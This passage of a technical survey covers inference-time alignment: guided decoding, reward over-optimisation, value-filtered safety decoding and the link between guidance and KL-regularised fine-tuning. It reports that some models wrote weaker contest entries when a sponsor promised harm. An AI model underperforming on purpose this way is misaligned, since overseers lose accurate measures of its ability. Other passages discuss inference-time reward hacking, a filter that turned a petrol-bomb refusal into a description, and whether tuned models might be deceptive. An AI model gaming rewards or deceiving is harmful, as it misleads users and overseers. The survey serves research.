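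GPT-4 preferred GenARM's responses to those of ARGS 65% of the time and the reverse 26% of the time, and it rated GenARM about equal to DPO. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, slightly less than ARGS. On a test of 805 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter guide recovered more than 70% of the difference between the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 with and without DPO. The version without DPO could already follow instructions. That 70% figure comes from comparing every model's responses with those of the smallest Tulu 2. When the responses were compared with GPT-4's instead, the share fell to about 60% with a correction for length and 50% without it.

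Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, apply the same rule to models that describe images. Their guide has 1.5 billion parameters, and the preferences in its training data come from the base model it guides. The base model describes an image once, then describes several altered copies and merges the results. The merged description counts as the better one in the training data. The guide raised scores by 8.6% on a test of general ability and 6.7% on a test for objects that are not in the picture. When the two models have different vocabularies, the program converts the guide's most likely tokens into text and splits that text into the base model's tokens. The match is rough because one token in the guide's vocabulary may be several in the base model's.

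### Using the ratio alone, or adding a search

The tilted distribution can still favour the worse of two responses. At β = 1, each extra unit of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to another by 2.7. If the better response has one more unit of reward but the reference model writes the worse one ten times as often, the tuned model still writes the worse one 3.7 times as often. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, regard this as a bias inherited from the reference model and remove it by choosing the token with the highest ratio π⁺/π⁻.

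Choosing tokens by the ratio alone produces broken text. If tuning raises the probability of a misspelling from 0.0001 to 0.001, its ratio of 10 is higher than that of nearly every sensible word. The new method therefore considers only tokens whose probability under π⁺ is at least a set fraction of the top token's. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one of six preference datasets, the average reward was 13.6 for the tuned model's greedy output, 15.6 for emulated fine-tuning and 19.3 for the new method. The reward model that gave these scores was trained on the same dataset, which favours a method that optimises the implicit reward so strongly. On AlpacaEval, an external test, the new method beat emulated fine-tuning in 44% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the model and the data.

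Integrated value guidance, by contrast, adds a separate value function. In *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) sample tokens with the DExperts formula. After every block of 30 tokens, the value function scores the candidate texts and the program keeps the best two. The table shows how often the responses beat those of GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length, when the ratio in the formula came from two 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 models.

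| Base model | Unguided | Ratio only | Block search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 10.0% | 10.1% | 13.8% | 16.5% |
| Llama 2 chat, 70B | 16.9% | 16.1% | 19.3% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 19.5% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 26.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 25.6% | 25.3% | 32.5% | 33.8% |

The ratio alone had almost no effect. These base models had already learned to follow instructions, so the large, easy gains seen in proxy-tuning were no longer available. The value function was much better at choosing blocks, but it had learned from a strong separate reward model, so the comparison doesn't show that ratios are inherently worse at this. The value function did badly at the level of single tokens, where it lowered Mistral's average score on one reward model from 2.05 to −8.01.

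The methods have different requirements. In the table, V is the value function, and a run is one pass of a model over the text to compute the next token's probabilities.

| Method | Rule for the next token | Model runs per token |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts | π0 × (π⁺/π⁻)^λ, likely tokens only | 1 base, 2 guide |
| Emulated fine-tuning, proxy-tuning | π0 × π⁺/π⁻ | 1 large, 2 small |
| GenARM | π0 × πr^λ | 1 base, 1 guide |
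| Integrated value guidance | π0 × (π⁺/π⁻)^λ, then keep blocks with the highest V | 1 base and 2 guide for each candidate, plus V once per block |
| Alignment-aware decoding | highest π⁺/π⁻ among likely tokens | 1 tuned, 1 untuned |

All of these methods need next-token probabilities, and the models must share a vocabulary unless a conversion like Chen and colleagues' is used. A commercial service gave only the top five tokens for GPT-3.5, so Liu, Han and colleagues could guide its answers to multiple-choice questions but not longer text. Small guides add little computation when the base model is very large, and Mitchell and colleagues made their method about 2.5 times faster by having the small tuned model propose several tokens at a time for the other models to check.

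### What else the difference carries

The ratio between a tuned model's probabilities and an untuned model's reflects everything that training changed. Suppose that raters liked thorough answers, and that tuning lowered a small model's chance of stopping after each sentence from 20% to 10%, which doubled its average response from 5 sentences to 10. If the same ratio is applied to a base model with a 50% chance of stopping after each sentence, that chance falls to 31% and the average response grows from 2 sentences to 3.25. The responses get longer whether or not the extra sentences make them more thorough.

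In the proxy-tuning experiments, the arithmetic guide had learned from solutions that put the final answer after four hash signs, and more than 99.7% of the guided models' solutions did the same, though no one had judged that format to be better. With the chat guide, the words whose probability rose most on misleading questions included "Here", "Additionally", "common" (as in "is a common myth") and "provide" (usually in "I cannot provide"). The arithmetic guide changed token probabilities more than twice as much on the left of an equals sign, where the reasoning is, as on the right (0.131 against 0.056). These results support the view that chat tuning mainly affects style and reasoning.

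Mitchell and colleagues go further, attributing the knowledge from pretraining to the base model and the abilities from fine-tuning to the ratio. But that division depends on what the model learns in fine-tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues trained a small model on news articles retrieved for a set of questions about recent events, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. The ratio then raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the small model was still far less accurate than GPT-3.5. That ratio is by definition an implicit reward, but here it added knowledge of recent events.

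Some of the chat habits may reflect raters' preferences. Raters may like polite refusals and warnings about common myths, and direct tuning might have taught the large model the same habits. But raters' preferences can't explain the hash signs or the news. The guide's implicit reward is higher for texts that contain any of these features, but we can't assume that the people who supplied the training data ranked texts in the same way.

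Choosing the two models carefully can remove some of the excess. Liu, Sap and colleagues trained their expert and anti-expert on comments from the same source, so that the habits of online commenters would largely cancel out. When they replaced the expert with the base model, the text became less fluent and more repetitive. Values that a guide acquired in pretraining should also cancel out if π⁻ shares them, but GenARM has no second model to cancel them.

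Adjusting λ strengthens or weakens the whole difference, so it doesn't separate the parts. As Liu, Han and colleagues raised λ from 0.2 to 2 on the misleading questions, the answers became steadily more truthful, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. They suspect that stronger guidance made the model decline to answer more often.

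## Excessive and unnecessary guidance

Stronger guidance can make text worse for three reasons. Some of the texts that the reward ranks highest may be bad. The sampler may be too inaccurate to produce the highest-ranked texts. Or the base model might have written something good without guidance. These problems need different remedies. Improving the reward model doesn't correct inaccurate sampling, and if the reward is wrong, more accurate sampling makes the text follow its errors more closely.

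### Telling the faults apart

Comparing the measured reward with an independent judgement as guidance gets stronger can help distinguish a wrong reward from poor sampling. When Khanov and colleagues put too much weight on the reward in ARGS, the measured reward itself fell, which suggests that the sampling was at fault. By contrast, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that as the weight in ARGS rose from 0.5 to 2, the average reward went up, but the share of comparisons that ARGS won or tied, with GPT-4 as judge, dropped below 40%. Capping each token's reward at 2 prevented this token-level over-optimisation even at the higher weights, perhaps because the cap removed extreme scores that were mostly errors.

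Sampling can fail even when every score is correct. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the guide gives the exact weight of each prefix and the program keeps the highest-scoring prefixes at each step. For texts of 40 tokens, the program can keep half a million prefixes and still miss the best text.

Too much guidance can also do harm when there is no reward model to exploit. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) describes a guidance method that contrasts a model's probabilities with those of a weaker state of the same model. Moderate strength helps, but at a strength of 0.8 a 1.4-billion-parameter model loses 8 points on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K and 10 points on a programming test. At 1.0, it loses 20 and 22 points.

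### Why quality rises and then falls

The mathematics of over-optimisation is clearest for best-of-N. Suppose a reward model ranks responses from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a response's true quality equals its rank up to 0.9, but responses in the top tenth rank there because of the reward model's errors and have a true quality of 0.

| N | Average rank of the selected response | Chance that it comes from the top tenth | Average true quality |
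|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 10% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 27% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 65% | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 99.5% | 0.00 |

Keeping the highest-scoring of three samples, instead of taking a single one, mostly replaces poor responses with decent ones, which the reward model can distinguish. But increasing the number of samples from three to fifty mostly replaces decent responses with ones the reward model overrates. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

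They prove a theorem about methods in which increasing the strength always raises the odds of a higher-ranked text relative to a lower-ranked one. These methods include best-of-N and many exponential families, such as the tilted distribution. They claim that, under some further conditions, average true quality has at most one turning point as the strength increases. It may rise and then fall, fall and then rise, rise throughout, or fall throughout. The theorem therefore doesn't make over-optimisation inevitable for every reward model, despite its name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

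The theorem is also too general, because it covers any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose that quality is 1 for ranks between 0.6 and 0.9 and between 0.99 and 0.9999, and 0 elsewhere. Under best-of-N, average quality rises to 0.57 at N = 4, falls to 0.29 at N = 25, rises to 0.94 at N = 500 and then falls again. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with the guidance strength. For best-of-N and the tilted distribution, the conclusion holds if true quality rises with rank to a single peak and then falls. That is plausible for a decent reward model with errors at the top ranks, but finding one peak doesn't rule out another.

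### Choosing the strength

HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the peak. It needs a set of responses with two scores each, one from the reward model and one from a trusted source, such as a better reward model that is too slow for everyday use. The program converts the reward model's scores to ranks, and then solves for the strength at which average true quality stops rising. For best-of-N, the equation is

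∫ g(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

where u is the rank and g(u) is the true quality at that rank. In the example with the worthless top tenth, the solution is N = 2.6, which rounds to 3.

Soft best-of-N draws one of the N candidates with probability proportional to exp(λ × reward), instead of always taking the one with the highest reward. At the right λ, the covariance between rank by reward and true quality is zero among the selected responses. If λ is any larger, a higher rank tends to go with lower quality among the responses users see.

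In a controlled test, researchers had a language model with 1.4 billion parameters write 60,000 responses to one prompt, then reversed the relation between reward and true quality among the top-ranked responses. Under best-of-N, true quality rose and then fell as N increased, and HedgeTune found the N at which it peaked. Even when the reversal covered only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N at its best strength scored about 10% higher on true quality than best-of-N once N reached about 50.

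In a more realistic test, the researchers trained small reward models on the choices of a larger one, which they also used as the true standard. In some runs, they added errors to a quarter of the choices. Where over-optimisation appeared, they could still find a good guidance strength by trying different settings and comparing the results. Some of the small reward models disagreed with the standard so badly that the best strength was zero, meaning no guidance. Because the standard was itself a reward model, the test can't show that the result is what people would want.

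### Penalising unfamiliar responses

HedgeTune lowers the pressure on every response alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try instead to identify the responses that the reward model is likely to misjudge. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the base model. On unusual responses the small network makes larger errors, and the program subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward:

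cautious score = reward − λ × prediction error

This is a form of pessimism, which means assuming the worst about options one knows little about. λ sets the size of the penalty, so a larger value means more caution.

The researchers used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and, after the arrow, at N = 512. BigBench-Hard is a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks.

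| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty adds 3.3 points at the best N and 9.6 points at N = 512. It reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it, since accuracy still falls 1.5 points from its peak. On the two harder tests, picking the most typical response without using the reward model worked best. This is a strong result for the penalty, but it also means that the reward model made the selection worse.

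Part of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, methodical but wrong solution near the top of 1,000 responses, although the solution lacked the required answer line. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. A network trained on typical GSM8K responses would detect the missing line even if it could not detect bad reasoning.

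### From whole texts to tokens

The experiments with HedgeTune and the pessimism penalty both tested selection among finished responses. How far their results apply to guided decoding depends on how exactly the program samples.

If the guide uses the exact weights, the finished texts follow the tilted distribution, so the analysis applies in full even though the program wrote them token by token. Exact sampling therefore doesn't protect against a wrong reward. In the earlier example, where the top tenth of texts is worthless, using rank as the reward gives an average true quality of 0.41 without guidance, 0.46 at λ = 2.5 and 0.29 at λ = 10.

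Approximate methods don't meet the theorem's condition. Controlled decoding, for example, changes the relative odds of positive film reviews that have the same reward, depending on how they open. Its output can't be predicted from the ranks of finished texts, so HedgeTune's equation doesn't apply. An operator can still generate texts at several strengths and have a trusted judge score each batch, which takes more work but requires fewer assumptions. The ARGS experiment shows that over-optimisation occurs at the token level, though it can't show that there is always a single peak.

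Pessimism would need more adaptation. A network trained on finished responses might treat every unfinished one as unusual, and Yu and colleagues did not test it on prefixes. The obvious remedy would be to train it on prefixes, as was done for reward models.

### Filtering tokens by value

Even with a correct reward, guidance can change text that needed no help. If a base model already answers most prompts safely, exponential weighting still alters the probabilities at every token where the candidates' values differ. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, replace the weighting with a threshold. The reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, so the value V of a prefix is the chance that the base model will finish it safely. The rule is

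new probability of v ∝ π0(v | x) if V(x, v) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

In the film example, with "positive" in place of "safe", a threshold of 0.3 excludes "dull", as the earlier ban did, and leaves probabilities of 0.6 for "fine" and 0.4 for "superb". The resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any next-token distribution that avoids low-value tokens. When every candidate passes the threshold, the base model's probabilities don't change.

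The program draws a token from the base model and keeps it if its value reaches the threshold c. If not, it draws up to 39 more candidates and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest value. A response whose tokens all pass on the first draw is exactly what the base model would have written.

An intervention is unnecessary if the filter rejects a token in a response that would have ended safely. Let p be the base model's chance of a safe response to the prompt. With the true value function, the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs is at most

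c / (1 − c) × the mean of (1 − p) / p over safe cases

If p is 0.9 for every prompt, then (1 − p)/p is 0.111. At c = 0.1, c/(1 − c) is also 0.111, and the bound is about 1.2%. At c = 0.5, the bound is about 11%.

The proof tracks the odds against a good ending, (1 − V)/V, as the text grows. Among texts that do end well, the average next value of these odds equals their present value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. In the film example, the odds against a positive review are 0.62/0.38, or 1.63, before the first word. Of the reviews that turn out positive, 13% open with "dull", which puts the odds at 9, 39% with "fine", which puts them at 1, and 47% with "superb", which puts them at 0.11. Weighted by these shares, the average is again 1.63.

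For V to fall below 0.1, the odds must exceed 9. When p is 0.9, the odds start at 0.111. A fair game that starts at 0.111 and never goes below zero can reach 9 with a probability of at most 0.111/9, the 1.2% above, because reaching 9 more often would raise its average above its starting value.

The mean over safe cases also simplifies to the overall ratio of unsafe to safe responses, because prompts with a high p contribute more of the safe responses and so get more weight. If 84% of a model's responses are safe, the bound at c = 0.5 is 0.16/0.84, or 19%, whichever prompts the unsafe ones come from. If only half are safe, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing.

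### Calibrating an imperfect value function

Nobody has the true value function, and with an estimate the odds no longer behave like a fair game. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set c by trial on held-out data:

1. The base model responds to prompts that played no part in training, and the researchers keep the safe responses.
2. For each one, the program records the lowest estimated value at any token. The filter would have disturbed the response only if this minimum were below c.
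3. The operator picks α, the largest acceptable share of disturbed safe responses, and the program chooses the highest c that respects it. With 100 safe responses and α = 5%, at most four of the minima may lie below c.

The chance of disturbing a new safe response is then at most α, however bad the estimates are. The guarantee requires new prompts and responses to come from the same source as the held-out ones, so it could fail for users who write unusual prompts. It also doesn't limit how many unsafe responses get through. A poor estimator leads to a low threshold, which leaves safe text alone but stops few unsafe responses.

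### Sensitivity to errors

If each estimated value may be wrong by up to η, then under exponential weighting with exp(λV), the errors can shift at most tanh(λη/2) of the probability from some tokens to others. For η = 0.05, that is 2.5% at λ = 1 and 24% at λ = 10. With the filter, an error has an effect only if it moves a token across the threshold.

In the film example, the values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With c = 0.3, errors of up to 0.1 don't change which tokens the filter keeps, but they can shift 19% of the probability under exponential weighting at λ = 4. With c = 0.45, the same errors could remove "fine" and shift 60% of the probability to "superb". The filter is more robust when few tokens have values near the threshold, but can be much worse when many do. The bounds apply to a single token, and errors can still grow over a long text.

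Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to their value estimates and compared the filter with controlled decoding. The filter's responses were more often harmless in 14 of 15 settings, partly because it was already ahead without noise. On one of the three datasets, the filter's harmless rate fell from 93.5% without noise to 87.5% with the most noise, while controlled decoding stayed at 79.5%. Controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, where a value of 1 rather than 0 makes a token only 1.22 times as likely. Guidance this weak amplifies errors only slightly, so the experiment hardly tests the claim that exponential weighting is more fragile.

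### What safety costs

The experiments used three open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. A small network read the base model's hidden states and estimated the chance of a safe ending. The table shows the percentage of harmless responses to prompts from Anthropic's collection and from BeaverTails, another safety dataset. The filter's standard errors are between 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points.

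| Allowed share of disturbed safe responses (α) | Anthropic's collection | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no filter | 84 | 86 |
| 5% | 83 | 86.5 |
| 25% | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| 45% | 93.5 | 90 |
| 65% | 96 | 92.5 |
| 85% | 96 | 95 |

At α = 5%, the filter makes no measurable difference to safety. The share of safe responses it changed closely followed α. Of 100 responses to prompts from Anthropic's collection, 84 would be safe without the filter. At α = 45%, the filter changes about 38 of these while reducing the number of unsafe responses from 16 to 6 or 7. Many of the changed responses may be just as good, but "selective" overstates how well the filter targets unsafe ones.

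The filter's responses were nevertheless much closer in meaning to the base model's than those of ARGS, controlled decoding and a third method. Part of this advantage may arise because the filter starts from the tokens the base model drew, which avoids the variation that occurs even between two ordinary runs of the same model. The filter matched or slightly beat the other methods in helpfulness on two datasets and had no advantage on the third.

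The language model Llama 3.1 8B labelled the training data for the value estimates and then evaluated the results. After the researchers adjusted its instructions to improve agreement, its safety labels matched theirs on 256 of 280 examples (91.4%). The filter could still look better than it is, because any errors it learned from Llama's labels would be counted as correct if Llama repeated them in the evaluation.

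Some unnecessary interventions made safe responses unsafe. In one case, the base model refused to explain how to make a petrol bomb, but after the filter changed a word or two in the refusal, the response went on to describe one. Something similar happened with a question about drug equipment, at the cautious setting of α = 5%. With the true value function, filtering can't lower the average safety of responses to any prompt, though individual responses can still get worse. The guarantee about the average doesn't hold when the value function is estimated.

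### Whose text the guide disturbs

An average can also hide greater harm to some groups. Xu, Pathak and colleagues, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), found that detoxification, including guidance with GeDi, made language models worse at predicting harmless text. The decline was larger for African American English and for text that mentions minority groups. They traced this to training data in which such text is often labeled "toxic", so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the mentions as signs of toxicity.

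The guarantee for value-filtered decoding doesn't rule out this kind of harm. Suppose one response in ten is in a minority dialect. A filter that disturbs half of the safe responses in that dialect and none of the others has an overall rate of 5% and would pass calibration at α = 5%. Calibrating separately on safe responses in each dialect would give each group its own guarantee, provided the safety labels are fair.

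Einbinder and colleagues measure side effects by helpfulness, a general quality score and similarity to the base model's text, none of which distinguishes between dialects. Their definition of safety carries a risk for discussions of minorities, because the judge is told to label a response unsafe if it contains a slur, even when the response quotes the word to explain that it is offensive. A value function trained on these labels will give low values to prefixes that lead to such an explanation, so the filter may block it when a reader asks why the word is hurtful.

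## Guided decoding and fine-tuning compared

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and guided decoding doesn't, but in the ideal case both produce the same texts with the same probabilities. A reader then can't tell from the texts alone which method produced them, so the texts are limited evidence of whose preferences they express.

### One target, two routes

The usual way to fine-tune on a reward is reinforcement learning. The network writes texts, a reward model scores them, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring texts become more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if reward is the only aim, the best possible network writes only the text or texts with the highest reward. If every positive film review earns 1, a network could write the same positive review forever without losing any reward.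 A more accurate reward wouldn't prevent this collapse, and even if one text really were the best, we wouldn't want a model that writes nothing else.

Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the base model:

J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π0)

A model that repeats one review now incurs a penalty. If the base model writes that review with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the divergence is 46. At β = 0.25, the penalty is 11.5, far more than the reward of 1.

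The best distribution under this objective is the tilted distribution, π*(X) = π0(X) exp(r(X)/β) / Z. Solving this for the reward, as in the derivation of the implicit reward, and substituting the result into the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the divergence depends on π, so maximising the penalised reward means getting as close as possible to π*.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this target as the result of Bayesian conditioning. Subtracting a constant from the reward changes only Z, so we can shift the rewards until the highest is 0. Then exp(r/β) lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as the probability that an imaginary judge approves the text. The tilted distribution is the base model's distribution given approval. For film reviews at β = 0.25, the judge approves every positive review and one in 55 of the others. A program could sample from π* exactly by drawing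 reviews from the base model and keeping each with probability exp(r/β). It would keep about 39% of them.

Fine-tuning searches for weights that bring the network's distribution close to π*, which statisticians call variational inference. The network may be unable to represent π* exactly. Decoding methods keep π0 and change how the program samples from it. Korbak and colleagues put rejection sampling, weighted decoding and PPLM in this group, although the last two are only rough approximations.

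### Choosing a target and reaching it

On this view, a developer steers a model by first choosing a target distribution, which Korbak and colleagues call modelling, and then choosing a way to produce texts from it, which they call inference. A ban on curse words also defines a target, by giving texts that contain them a weight of 0 and all others a weight of 1, so the target doesn't have to come from an exponential. Modelling can fail without inference failing, as with the wrong rewards in the previous section, and the reverse happens when the sampler is inaccurate.

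Korbak and colleagues also argue that this kind of fine-tuning works because it keeps the model close to a target, not because it maximises reward. Reinforcement learning without the penalty makes text repetitive and less fluent. Some methods that minimise a different divergence from a target work well even though they aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning. They admit that their account doesn't explain some regularities, such as the finding in one large experiment that average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence throughout training.

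The account also takes the reward as given. Korbak and colleagues note that annotators agreed only 68% of the time in one well-known project and 72% in another. Even a perfect sample from the target distribution may therefore express a compromise that matches no individual annotator's preferences.

### Reinforcement learning without the weights

Sampling is useful when a company sells access to a model but keeps its weights private. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, use it to imitate reinforcement learning on such models. Their method, AMC, steers agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. It doesn't need next-token probabilities, because it chooses among whole steps that the agent has already taken:

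1. The researchers run the agent on training tasks and train a smaller open model to predict, from an unfinished run, the reward still to come.
2. On a new task, 15 copies of the agent work in parallel.
3. At selected steps, the program draws 15 runs from the current 15, with replacement. The odds favour runs whose predicted total reward has risen, so promising runs multiply and weak ones disappear.
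4. When the runs end, the program returns the one with the highest reward.

With an exact value function, the weighted runs approach the tilted distribution as the number of copies grows. In practice, the value model predicts the average reward instead of the average of the exponentiated reward, the same shortcut as in controlled decoding. Picking the best run in the last step also differs from drawing one at random from π*.

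The table shows average scores on a simulated shopping site, a set of science experiments and a crafting game.

| Agent and task | One run | Best of 15 | AMC, 15 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, shopping | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, science | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, crafting | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.1, shopping | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1, science | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
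| GPT-5.1, crafting | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from having 15 attempts. AMC adds between 0.02 and 0.12 in five cases and loses 0.10 in the sixth. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1 was already so good at crafting that its runs varied too little for the value model to learn from, so the program discarded some good runs.

They also compared AMC with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which served in AMC as both the agent and the starting point for the value model. Once AMC had 25 copies, it scored higher than GRPO on the science tasks. The GRPO scores came from another team's paper. Even equal scores wouldn't show that the two methods behave alike, since different distributions over runs can earn the same average reward.

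### An argument from identical outputs

The equivalence supports an argument about where a preference is located:

1. A base model, a reward and a value of β determine exactly one tilted distribution.
2. A fine-tuned network and a guided sampler can both, in principle, produce it.
3. Many other pairs of base model and reward determine the same distribution.
4. These pairs divide the preference differently between the base model and the reward.
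5. Outputs alone therefore don't show where the preference is.

The third premise follows from a short calculation. Let f be any function that assigns a number to each text. Replace the base model with one proportional to π0(X) exp(f(X)/β), and replace the reward with r(X) − f(X). In the product, f cancels:

π0(X) exp(f(X)/β) × exp((r(X) − f(X))/β) = π0(X) exp(r(X)/β)

Suppose only two reviews are possible, one praising the film and one criticising it. The base model writes the first 38% of the time and the second 62% of the time. Their rewards are 1 and 0 respectively, and β is 1. The table shows four choices of f.

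| f | Base model's chance of praise | Reward for praise minus reward for criticism | Final chance of praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 1 | 62% |
| r | 62% | 0 | 62% |
| −log π0 | 50% | 0.51 | 62% |
| 2r | 82% | −1 | 62% |

In the second row, both reviews get the same reward, so the preference comes entirely from the base model. It comes entirely from the reward in the third row, where the base model gives both reviews equal probability. Korbak (2024) notes in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that when the base model is uniform like this, the KL penalty becomes a bonus for spreading probability widely. In the last row, the reward penalizes praise, but the system still praises the film 62% of the time.

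Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a related result about people and other agents whose planning may be faulty. An observer can't tell from behaviour alone how much of it comes from the agent's goals and how much from its way of planning. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one. They conclude that the observer has to add assumptions that can't be inferred from the behaviour.

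A guided language model is easier to study than a person because its parts are separate files. The operator knows which row of the table describes the system, so the argument shows a limit on what readers can infer from texts, but not that the question has no answer. The fourth premise also assumes a neutral point. The base model in the third row is neutral only if an even split between the two reviews expresses no preference, and it isn't clear what an even split would be for real texts, which differ in length and subject.

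All four systems have the same "preferences" in the sense of an output pattern, which anyone can measure from their texts. They differ in their written rankings, the second sense, and the outputs don't show these rankings. None of the rows shows whether the system pursues a goal, which is the third sense.

### Do the two routes really match?

The second premise is true only of ideal methods. Real methods deviate from the target in characteristic ways. For example, controlled decoding can favour positive reviews that open with "superb" over equally rewarded ones that open with "dull". Someone who knew the base model and the reward could probably identify the method from enough reviews.

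This weakens the second premise, but the conclusion still holds because whatever distribution a system actually produces has an implicit reward relative to π0, and any f can then shift the preference between the two. The errors don't reliably identify the method either, because a network fine-tuned to imitate guided texts would learn their peculiarities. Hwang and colleagues suggest training a smaller network on AMC in roughly this way to reduce the computation needed.

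A guided model and a fine-tuned model that match on every prompt tested so far may still differ on new ones. Suppose both produce identical, favorable film reviews in English, and a user then asks for one in German. If the guide's classifier doesn't work in German and gives every token the same score, the guided model will write what the base model would have written. The fine-tuned model might still praise the film, because training changed weights that it uses in both languages.

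More outputs can thus distinguish systems that looked the same. But locating the preference also requires assumptions about how guides and tuned networks respond to unfamiliar prompts. More prompts don't make the split unique, because the function f can also depend on the prompt. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise find that observing an agent in more environments can't remove the ambiguity they describe.

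### The same text from different networks

Networks that produce identical outputs can also differ internally. Suppose developers fine-tune a network with a reward from probes, which are small classifiers that detect signs of truthfulness in its internal states. They then train a second network until its texts match the first one's. The first network will probably score higher on the probes, because its training pushed its internal states towards whatever raises the score. The probes are now less trustworthy for that network.

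Some AI safety researchers conclude that conditioning a predictor differs in kind from tuning it with reinforcement learning. A base model learns to predict text, and its training penalises any bias in the predictions, including a bias that would serve a goal. Conditioning changes what the model predicts from, but its outputs are still predictions. After reinforcement learning, the model's output probabilities are no longer estimates of what comes next, and its internal states may have changed to serve some goal. On this view, a tuned model might itself be deceptive rather than just portraying a deceptive character, as a conditioned model might.

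The thought experiment is convincing, but the further inference goes too far. We know the training objective in both cases (prediction error in one, estimated reward in the other), but we can't tell from it what the network computes. A predictor that portrays a deceptive character can also do the same damage as a deceptive network if its outputs control anything. Korbak and colleagues show that the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a conditioned distribution, so any difference between the two cases must come from how the network reaches that target or how far it misses.

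Unlike fine-tuning, guided decoding usually leaves the base model's internal processing unchanged for any given prefix. But the guide is also a trained network. In proxy-tuning, it includes a small fine-tuned language model, so the guide may contain anything that tuning creates inside a network.

There is some evidence that preference tuning creates something in the model. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) gave models a choice between two meaningless "zones". While a model wrote about one zone, the researchers shifted its internal activity towards a pattern associated with good or bad states. They then stopped the intervention and recorded which zone the model chose. In seven open models, the intervention shifted the choice, partly by changing what the models had written. The shift persisted when the researchers kept all the text the same and varied only the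 stored hidden states.

This dependence on hidden states was nearly absent in a base model and appeared during training with DPO. A guide that reads only text would give the same scores in both conditions, so it couldn't reproduce the effect by itself. A guide that reads hidden states or contains a tuned language model might. Berg and Kaiser consider the result consistent with a link between good or bad states and goal-directed behaviour. However, the choice between zones is highly artificial and doesn't show that the models would work towards the preferred state.

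### When choices don't lead to effort

Many researchers infer preferences from consistent choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests models' choices against six conditions from economics, including transitivity, and concludes that the results broadly support treating the models as agents with stable preferences. But even a ranking of texts by length is transitive, so consistency is weak evidence of what else a ranking affects.

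Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't write better when the prize was an outcome they ranked highly. Neither a larger gap between the two outcomes in a model's ranking nor letting the model reason before writing an essay made a difference. The models could have written better, since their entries for high-ranked outcomes were no better than those from an ordinary prompt, and a prompt with an exhortation easily beat the ordinary one. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced the better entry 61.2% of the time.

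The models may have recognized that the competition was imaginary, but the consequences described in the prompt could still affect the quality of their entries. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no stated cause. The researchers chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this effect may reflect that training more than any ranking of outcomes.

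Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found a closer connection between preference and advice. They asked five leading models to rank possible recipients of donations, and two ways of asking gave nearly the same order (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). In separate conversations, the models' donation advice closely matched their rankings (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). The models also refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low. The request for advice described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own rankings.

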